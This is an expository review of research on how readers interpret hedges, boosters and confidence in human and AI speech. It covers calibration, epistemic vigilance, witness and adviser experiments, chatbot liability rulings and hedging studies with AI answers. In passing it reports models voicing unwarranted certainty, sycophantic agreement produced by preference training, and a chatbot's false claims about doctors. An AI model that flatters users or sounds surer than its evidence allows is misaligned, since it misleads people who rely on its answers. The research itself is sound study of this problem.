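# How people read certainty from AI phrasing, and what hedging norms models should follow

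## What hedges are and how listeners judge speakers

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "probably", "may" or "I'm not sure, but". A booster, such as "clearly" or "definitely", raises it. Listeners use both, along with what they know about the speaker and the subject, to decide how much weight to give an answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce hedges and boosters because they learned to write from human writing. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether readers can interpret a model's wording as they would a person's.

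Suppose three people are asked what year the Suez Canal opened. One answers "1869", another "Probably 1869", and the third "I'm not sure, but I think 1869". They all name the same year, but a listener may draw different conclusions about the risk of error. From the flat answer, the listener may infer that the speaker sees no reason for doubt, or none worth mentioning, and will stand behind the date. The speaker who says "probably" admits some risk but doesn't say how much, and could mean 60% or 90%. "I'm not sure, but" describes the speaker's own doubt without giving any odds, so it is sensible to look the date up before printing it.

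"Probably" is a probability word, meaning a word or phrase that stands for a range of chances, which can be very wide. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models put uncertainty into words, cites experiments in which people used and understood "possible" for chances anywhere between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also read the same word as a higher chance when the event is common. Their readings also vary with subject matter and culture, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026).

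Because the force of a hedge depends so much on who hears it, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it from the listener's side. In their notation the verbal uncertainty of an utterance is

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where P is the claim, U the words, C the context, and Pr the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing those words. If "1869" leaves a listener 95% sure and "probably 1869" leaves the same listener 75% sure, the two answers score 0.05 and 0.25. The definition also covers answers that sound doubtful without any of the usual hedge words, such as one that opens with "Hmm".

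### A hundred answers, twenty of them wrong

Suppose a speaker, human or machine, gives 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. The speaker hedges 30 of the answers, and 15 of those are wrong. Of the 70 unhedged answers, 5 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 15 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Unhedged | 65 | 5 | 70 | 7% |
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |

A reader who ignores the wording should give every answer a 20% chance of being wrong. A hedge raises that to 50%, and the lack of one lowers it to about 7%. The speaker hedged 75% of the wrong answers and just under 19% of the right ones, so hedges are four times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. By Bayes' rule, a hedge therefore multiplies the odds of error by four, from 1:4 to 1:1.

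Selective hedging helps when the reader doesn't have time to check every answer. A reader who can check only 30 of the 100 answers will catch 15 of the 20 errors by checking the hedged ones, compared with 6 on average by picking answers at random. If the speaker hedges all 100 answers or none of them, the reader is back to catching 6 on average, even though hedging everything may make the speaker seem modest and hedging nothing may make them seem expert.

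Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows discrimination, but those two speakers lack it. Suppose a reader is given one right answer and one wrong answer, each drawn at random, and has to identify the wrong one. A reader who picks the hedged answer, and guesses when the wording is alike, will be correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a reader who has no hedges to use.

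Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. A speaker can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination, meaning that their stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A speaker who attaches "there's an 80% chance this is right" to all 100 answers is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them are right. The reader learns the overall error rate but not which 20 answers to doubt. Hedges can also discriminate between answers but be poorly calibrated. Suppose readers of the table take a hedge to mean "80% likely" and a flat answer to mean "certain". The hedges sort the answers as well as before, but readers will believe the hedged ones far too often, because half of those are wrong.

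Reliance is acting on an answer or agreeing with it, whereas trust is an attitude. People can rely on someone they don't much trust, as when they follow a stranger's directions because nobody else is around. Overreliance means accepting answers that are wrong. A reader who accepts every unhedged answer in the table and rejects every hedged one accepts 5 wrong answers and misses 15 correct ones.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, describes this with two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how readily the reader trusts any output. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" can only move the criterion, whereas hedges that appear on some answers and not on others could improve sensitivity. Kubsch also holds that a reader who believes an answer because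 it sounded confident is badly calibrated even when the answer is right. That seems too harsh if the speaker is the one in the table, whose tone is good evidence, but it is fair if the reader has never had a chance to compare the tone with the errors. Most readers are in that position, since hardly anyone who asks a question has such a table.

A language model's internal confidence is how sure it is by a measure other than its wording. Researchers may measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, or from its consistency over repeated samples. Ji and colleagues have the model answer the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten samples that all give 1869 yield an entropy of 0, while five that give 1869 and five that give 1859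 yield about 0.69. Hedging is faithful when the certainty of the wording matches the internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is deserved. If the correct answer is 1869, a model that states 1859 without hedging in all ten samples is still faithful, even though it is wrong.

### Doubt, evidence and chance

Speakers use hedges for more than flagging likely error. Someone who says "The bus probably leaves at nine" may have a shaky memory of the timetable. A doctor who says "The drug probably helps with migraine" may have read every trial and found that the results conflict. Someone who says "You probably won't roll a six" knows exactly how dice behave, so the hedge reflects neither doubt nor poor evidence.

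Philosophers of science have long separated a speaker's doubt from chance in the world. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the psychology, distinguishes external probabilities, which belong to games of chance, statistical trends and causal tendencies, from internal ones, which express degrees of belief or a lack of knowledge. The same number can express either kind. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* compares the toss of a fair coin with a chess game between two people picked at random. Heads has a probability of 0.5, and so does a win for either player, but only the chess probability changes when we learn more, for example that one player is a grandmaster.

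Everyone who knows a field shares the uncertainty that comes from weak or conflicting evidence, so it isn't a private doubt, and better studies could settle the matter, so it isn't chance. *This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on risk assessment, uses a distinction by van der Bles and colleagues that covers this case. They separate direct uncertainty about the outcome, which speakers express as a likelihood or a range, from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the underlying knowledge. A speaker can report both at once, as in "about a 70% chance, going by two small studies".

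The difference matters because the listener should respond differently in each case. If the speaker has a poor memory for bus times, a timetable will fix the problem. If the trials disagree, a second source will only report the same disagreement, and the patient may want a decision that is easy to reverse. With dice, there is nothing to look up, and the listener should plan for both outcomes. The reader can't tell from a bare "may" which of these situations they are in. The difference also makes hedges hard to score against errors, since "the trials disagree" can be a completely correct answer that deserves full confidence.

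Small changes in phrasing can make the source of uncertainty clear. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* asks its communicators to write that experts consider something "90% certain", and to avoid "90% probability", so that readers don't mistake a judgment for a frequency. But presenting uncertainty as a personal judgment may make speakers seem less knowledgeable. *When leaders disclose uncertainty* describes an earlier experiment in which participants rated people who said "There is an X% probability" as more knowledgeable than people who said "I am X% certain", even though the number was the same.

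Some hedges don't express uncertainty. A colleague who writes "you might want to check the second paragraph" may be sure it contains a mistake and is being polite. A company that prints "results may vary" under every advertisement is protecting itself from complaints. One rough test is to ask whether the speaker would drop the hedge if they became certain. The colleague and the company would both keep theirs, so neither hedge should change anyone's estimate of the facts. Hedges meant to avoid blame do more harm when they appear in every answer, because readers can no longer tell which hedges signal real uncertainty.

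### Epistemic vigilance

Listeners judge an answer by more than its hedges. In their influential paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. They use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks these mechanisms perform, which listeners use to decide whom and what to believe.

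Their account depends on separating understanding from acceptance. In one of their examples, Andy hears that Joan is to bring champagne to a party and objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He easily understands Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, but he may still not believe it. To understand her, he has to take what they describe as a tentative stance of trust, interpreting her words as if he were going to accept them. The same words also prompt him to check the claim, and he accepts it only if he finds no reason for doubt.

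The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued that people automatically believe what they hear and examine it afterwards, if at all. His participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When he distracted them during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. They point to later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, who used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Together, the two results suggest that people check a statement more when more depends on whether it is true, but they don't show that people always check.

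Vigilance toward the source means judging whom to believe. A reliable source is competent, meaning she has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. She needs to be both, since Joan may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging every speaker afresh on every topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. When Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, the participants' trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

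Vigilance toward the content means deciding what to believe regardless of who is speaking. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you must give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. This check takes little effort because understanding Lucy's remark has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind. But it only works if you have such beliefs. People often ask questions because they know little about the subject, and then they have to rely on the source.

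When a speaker hedges, she in effect reports how competent she is on that particular claim, so the listener doesn't have to work it out. Children seem to learn to use this information early; the paper cites evidence that three-year-olds already notice that some assertions are stronger than others. But hedges are useful only if the speaker is honest about her doubts, and someone selling a print has good reason not to mention them.

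### Why speakers are mostly honest

Sperber and colleagues think that vigilance is a large part of what keeps communication worthwhile. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone is keeping half an eye on everyone else. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, objects that people do watch for deception but are bad at catching it. A large review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij found that people tell lies from truths with an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The signs that people look for are mostly worthless. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, only 5 found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers do, while 6 found the reverse and 35 found no relationship.

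Michaelian also rejects the evidence offered on the other side. People judge a face in a tenth of a second, but that doesn't show that they judge it accurately. In the experiments with children, the experimenters told the children which puppet was a liar or let them watch it give wrong answers, so the results show that children can use a known reputation, not that they can detect a lie. If listeners are this poor at detecting lies and communication still works, most speech must be honest for some other reason. Michaelian's explanation is that lying burdens the speaker. Liars risk their reputation, feel bad about lying, and have to work harder, since they must suppress the truth, keep an invented story coherent and watch the listener for suspicion. Where lies are rare, it is sensible to believe people by default, and vigilance is only "weakly effective", meaning that listeners grow suspicious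 when somebody behaves oddly.

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, reverses the explanation, arguing that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as vigilance. Michaelian grants that lies often come out later, through physical evidence or other people's testimony, and that known liars lose their audience, but he classes this as ordinary sensitivity to evidence because it happens after the conversation. If a listener who remembers who misled her and stops listening counts as vigilant, then the damage to a liar's reputation is a result of vigilance, and the 54% figure does little to weaken Sperber's case, since it measures only how well people detect lies as they hear them. Lying also takes effort, but that deterrent is harder to credit to the listener. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic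 Vigilance* (2016) extends Sperber's argument to cooperation in general, suggesting that where people choose their partners and attend to motives, being trustworthy may be the surest way to look it. The dispute continues, and *Watching the watchmen* (2023) argues that vigilance-based models fail to explain honesty.

Her listeners' memory or her own discomfort holds a human speaker's words to what she knows. She is therefore committed to her claim, in the sense that she accepts a penalty if it proves false, and this commitment is a main reason why confidence is informative. A language model has no acquaintances to lose and needs no extra effort to write a false sentence, so its tone follows its chance of being right only as far as training has linked the two. The link can be weak. Ji and colleagues found average correlations of only 0.34 and 0.28 between the uncertainty in two models' wording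 and the uncertainty in their repeated samples. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked for a mechanism in one small model, Qwen3-4B, using puzzles about a pencil in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes open, the model should have written "might", but in 14% of such cases it answered with certainty. Its default was assertive wording, and hedging depended on a small set of internal features; suppressing 20 of them reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero. A larger model may work differently, but the example shows that a model can sound certain simply because nothing activated the features that produce a hedge. Readers can't distinguish such a sentence from a well-grounded one by its wording, and as Kubsch observes, fluent and confident prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is.

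## Experiments with confident witnesses and unsure advisers

People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more than a hesitant one, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students read two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The adviser's confidence also made them think the adviser knew more, and in the third experiment it made them think the adviser had got more calls right.

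A listener who only counts correct calls can easily rate an overconfident adviser as highly as a well-calibrated one. If two advisers both expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do, they have the same number of correct calls. But if one gave each stock a 70% chance of rising and the other gave each a 95% chance, only the first was well calibrated.

Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy often works. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that in many earlier studies of advice, the more confident advisers were also more accurate, so people may have been right to follow them. To find out whether listeners care about anything besides confidence, experimenters have to separate confidence from accuracy.

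### Mistakes on the witness stand

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had 48 students act as mock jurors and each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either was absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, claiming that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

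The students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that an uncertain prosecution witness who made an error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none.

That is only about a dozen readers per version, but a second experiment with 103 participants found the same reversal. Two witnesses gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistakes were unrelated to the accident, but participants seem to have treated them as evidence of how reliable each witness's confidence was in general.

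In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) proposed that people presume a speaker is well calibrated until they learn otherwise. On this view, listeners rely on the confidence heuristic only until they see how the speaker's confidence compares with the facts.

Comparing a speaker's confidence with her accuracy takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* describes four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. In one set-up, two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident both times, while the other was confident only about the fact she had right. Adults later believed the witness whose confidence matched her accuracy, and children believed the one who was always confident. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later paper on preschoolers, notes that adults under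 cognitive load (extra demands on their attention) chose as the children did.

### Why confident speakers pay for mistakes

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains the reversal by treating confidence as a sign of commitment, which gives listeners a reason to believe the speaker. This account predicts that confident messages will persuade more, and that a speaker believed for her confidence will lose trust if she turns out to be wrong. She should lose less if people believed her for another reason, such as her expertise.

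In one set of experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one, and more often followed the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. Other participants chose between two advisers who differed in competence instead of confidence, and followed the competent one. After bad advice, the competent adviser lost less trust than the confident one had. This difference is hard to explain if people simply punish whoever misled them, but it fits the idea that a confident speaker has made something like a promise.

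A small calculation shows how the penalty keeps confidence informative. Let b be what a speaker gains when listeners believe her more readily, c the reputation she loses if a confident claim fails, and p the chance that she is wrong. If a hedged error costs her nothing, she gains from sounding confident only when

p < b / c

With b = 1 and c = 4, she should sound confident only when her chance of error is below 25%, so a listener who hears a confident claim learns that the risk is low. But the penalty depends on somebody noticing the error. If listeners notice only a share d of her errors, the condition becomes

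p < b / (d × c)

If listeners notice half of a speaker's errors, she can sound confident without being worse off for it as long as her chance of being wrong is at most 50%. If they notice a quarter or fewer, she always benefits from sounding confident, so listeners learn nothing from her confidence.

Speakers can also be wrong despite excellent evidence, or right by luck. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested both cases in online experiments with 108 and 109 participants. Two witnesses to a car accident identified the same man as a passenger. One was confident about everything, and the other about everything except the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose deposition they believed after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the identification was right, and again after learning how good the evidence was.

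In the first experiment, the witnesses were wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, they were right, but camera footage showed that the passenger's back was turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants had learned | Confident witness | Unconfident witness | Share believing the confident witness |
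|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| They couldn't have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Learning about the twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, though he still scored slightly lower than at the start. In the second experiment, the confident witness ended up less credible than the unconfident one, even though he had identified the right man. Participants cared whether his evidence justified his confidence, and they could judge that only because the experimenters showed them the evidence.

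The unconfident witness's rating hardly changed, staying between 3.79 and 4.10. A speaker who hedges seems to lose a little credibility at the start but almost none if the claim turns out to be wrong.

Speakers who show confidence nonverbally can avoid the penalty without hedging. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018), participants assessed possible collaborators or advisers who showed overconfidence or caution, either in words or nonverbally. Both forms of overconfidence helped at first. Once participants saw how these people had performed, they viewed those who had been overconfident in words more negatively than the cautious ones. But they still preferred people who had shown overconfidence nonverbally, unless it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

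Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since it is hard to hold someone accountable for a confident posture. A chatbot can similarly sound confident without boosters such as "definitely", and users may find it just as hard to hold the chatbot accountable for that tone.

### When accuracy is hard to see

The mock jurors learned about the errors without any effort, but Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and better estimates improved their chance of winning a $100 prize. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers said they were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate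 advisers always named the correct ten-pound band, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

Participants rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84), much as in the courtroom experiments.

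Sah and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved people's estimates:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and settles on 164 has an influence score of 14/20, or 0.7. Accurate advisers averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, but confidence made no significant difference. Participants rated the overconfident adviser as less credible, but the study found no sign that they followed that adviser less than an unconfident one who made the same errors.

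A second study, with 377 people, compared free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, feedback that participants had to buy, and no feedback. Free feedback again led participants to rate overconfident advisers poorly. Without free feedback, confident advisers had an influence of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, and whether the advice was correct made no difference.

In the paid condition, feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned only two. Most participants never bought feedback. Those with a confident adviser were less likely to buy it (35%) than those with an unconfident one (53%). Confident advisers again had more influence, with influence scores of 0.77 against 0.54 for unconfident ones. The gap came from participants who never bought feedback, among whom confident advisers scored 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Among those who did buy it, the scores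 were 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Confidence made listeners more likely to accept the advice and less likely to find out whether it was wrong, which weakens the hope that reputation will keep speakers honest. In the calculation, a confident tone lowers d, the share of errors that listeners notice, and so reduces the penalty for using that tone. The stakes here were small, and people may check more when deciding on surgery, but most questions people ask a chatbot are closer in stakes to guessing a stranger's weight.

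### Unsure advisers and uncertain forecasts

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people's reactions to uncertain advice depend on how the adviser expresses the uncertainty. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

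One explanation is that "I'm not sure" describes the speaker's lack of knowledge, while a range describes the event and takes some knowledge to give. A forecaster who says a team will score between 80 and 110 points has told the listener something useful.

The 2018 studies measured people's opinions of advice, and Sah and colleagues found that these can differ from the advice's influence. In a 2023 follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons measured whether people used the advice. The 12 studies had 17,615 participants, and most of the questions were about upcoming sports matches. Participants made their own prediction and then saw an adviser's. Some read only that the best prediction was 45 total points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their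 own prediction or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it included the interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people who know the future is uncertain may distrust a bare number. The interval also lets people check their own guess, and someone whose guess falls outside it may follow the advice instead.

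In ten of the studies the adviser was a statistical model, so people will evidently accept numerical uncertainty from a machine. But the intervals came from past results, betting odds and other real data. A language model can write an identical sentence, such as "a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points", without any such data.

People also differ in how they use the confidence heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. However, Price and Stone found that students who enjoyed effortful thought leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought may be different from stopping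 to question a first impression, which the puzzles require.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, and could gain from this even if their average confidence fell. This is encouraging for selective hedging, since a speaker who expresses doubt about only some answers may seem more knowledgeable than one who sounds sure of everything.

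### What a model or its maker can lose

A language model doesn't face the consequences for misplaced confidence that a witness does. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) think this matters to whether chatbots can make assertions at all. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), they hold that an agent can assert something only if the agents it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn add that humans can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, in which case a person or company can be held responsible for the claim.

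German courts have begun to hold businesses responsible for what their AI systems tell people. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a case in Hamm over a beauty-treatment company's website chatbot. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot falsely told consumers that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for what it told people, whatever data had gone into it. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, as Live Science reports in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, although Google could still appeal.

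Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can pass so easily to the makers. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out that we usually hold people responsible for what they could control or foresee, and that makers can't reliably control or foresee what a learning system does. That defence is stronger for a single odd sentence than for a steady rate of confident errors, which a company can measure before release.

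Even where the maker is liable, the penalty works differently from a witness's. A court acts only when a false claim does enough harm for somebody to sue, which a wrong date for the Suez Canal would not, and how confident the claim sounded may not matter. A maker may also lose customers if its product is often wrong, but that penalizes poor average accuracy and gives the maker only a weak reason to ensure that claims marked "definitely" are right more often than those marked "probably".

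People also have to notice the error. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as Sah's participants in the paid condition, because checking means stopping to find another source. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots could indicate their reliability, some users said they would use an AI's confidence to decide which answers to check. That saves time if the confident answers are more accurate, but otherwise users will leave unchecked the errors that would have given them reason to distrust the tone. Several users also changed their minds about what an AI's confidence meant during a single interview.

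People seem willing to blame a machine when they catch it saying something false. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie lied to 40 students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt, costing them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% said it was at least somewhat morally accountable, placing it between a person and a vending machine. But the students had found the items themselves, so they were in a better position to know the robot was wrong than chatbot users often are.

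In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 31% of participants attributed control to the humans behind the AI, including users as well as developers.

None of this shows whether people penalise a chatbot more for a confident error than for a hedged one, as they do with human advisers. It also doesn't show whether people then trust the chatbot less or its maker less. Two projects address parts of these questions. HERA's *NIHAI*, a European project on norms for conversations with AI, is running experiments to compare what people expect of assertions by chatbots and humans. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, plan to show 180 people conflicting answers from an AI and a human, and to vary which source is described as more accurate.

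### The Cognitive Trojan Horse

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that people might not be on their guard with AI at all because of the cues that epistemic vigilance relies on. People who speak fluently about a difficult subject have usually thought about it, and people who take trouble over someone else's problem usually care. A language model can easily produce fluent, attentive answers whether or not they are right.

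Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals". The model isn't faking its fluency or helpfulness, but these qualities don't mean what they would mean in a person. We have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts because we can see that they take little effort to make and that the advertiser wants our money. With a chatbot, he argues, we can't see how little effort is involved and there is no obvious motive, so we stop being vigilant.

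The weak point in Maynard's argument is that a speaker with nothing to lose has no incentive to be careful, even if it also has nothing to gain by deceiving. The commitment account implies that listeners should discount such a speaker's confidence. Maynard is right only if people notice that the chatbot has no motive to lie but overlook that it faces no penalty for being wrong. They may well do so. Sah's participants followed confident advisers who faced no penalty, but they thought these advisers were people, so the result suggests a general weakness in how we treat confidence, not one peculiar to AI.

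Michaelian's case against strong vigilance raises a similar difficulty. If people are already poor at spotting lies as they hear them, AI may have little defence to bypass.

Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and the evidence he cites is indirect. The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, had nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models, and found that AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. But a message can persuade because it contains better arguments, which a vigilant reader should accept. Gerlich's survey of 666 people found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, though Maynard notes that less critical people may simply use AI more. Sharma and colleagues showed that training on human preferences makes models tend to agree with users, but this doesn't show whether users would see through the flattery.

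He also overstates the case when he writes that models sound equally confident whether their training data on a topic was rich or sparse. Ji and colleagues found that two models' wording was weakly linked to their internal uncertainty.

Maynard expects the effect to shrink when users have been warned, face high stakes, know the subject, compare sources or repeatedly see the AI fail. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and trust themselves to catch its mistakes. Reflective participants in Palmeira and Heath's experiments were suspicious of high confidence, which gives some reason to doubt that speculation, though they were judging forecasters, not chatbots.

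One experiment suggests that people don't always accept what a confident AI tells them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive after seeing an AI's verdict. With a low-accuracy model, participants disagreed most when the AI called a statement deceptive, rating it on average 22 points more truthful than the AI had. The gap tended to widen as the AI became more confident.

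The gap between people's answers and the AI's verdict would widen somewhat as the AI became more confident even if people ignored it, so the widening doesn't by itself show that confidence put them off. A person who always answers 50 out of 100 is 10 points away from a verdict of 60 and 45 away from a verdict of 95. The experiment shows that people can hear a confident AI verdict and keep their own opinion. This may be easier when the AI is accusing somebody of lying than when it is answering a question they couldn't answer themselves.

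## Experiments that add hedges to AI answers

Researchers can test what a hedge does by showing some people an AI answer with the hedge and others the same answer without it. If the two groups then act differently, the hedge is almost certainly the reason, since the answers are otherwise the same. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with 404 people in the United States in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Participants had to answer questions as well as rate the AI, so the experiment measured both reliance and trust.

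### Medical questions with hedges placed at random

Kim and colleagues asked each participant eight yes-or-no medical questions. They chose questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory and that a quick web search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI system A". Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated these answers, with links to sources, in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

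The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. In the first, every AI answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". In the second, half the answers opened instead with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure" or "I'm not certain"), followed by a phrase such as "but it seems to me" or "but I would guess". In the third, half the answers opened with an impersonal hedge ("It's unclear", "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty"), followed by "but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

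Researchers also assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A good human adviser's doubts would help the listener judge which answers might be wrong, but random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of the wording alone.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
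| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Participants who saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had smaller effects in the same direction that could have been chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The only clear difference between the two was that people who saw first-person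 hedges were less willing to use the system.

Participants who never saw the AI did best. The AI answered only half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than chance, while participants with a search engine got 74% right. When an AI is this inaccurate, almost anything that makes people ignore it will raise their scores. With a much more accurate model, users would have fewer errors to catch, and hedges could more often put them off a correct answer. The nine-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how first-person hedges would affect users of a better system.

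### What the hedges did to right and wrong answers

Separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong is more useful. Kim and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis, reporting how often participants were correct. Because the questions had only two possible answers, these figures also show the share of participants whose answers matched the AI's.

| Share who gave the same answer as the AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
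|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | about 92% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Hedges reduced overreliance on the AI, but much of it remained. Even when a wrong answer began with "I'm not sure, but", about half of participants still gave it as their own, compared with 35% of people who hadn't seen the AI's answer.

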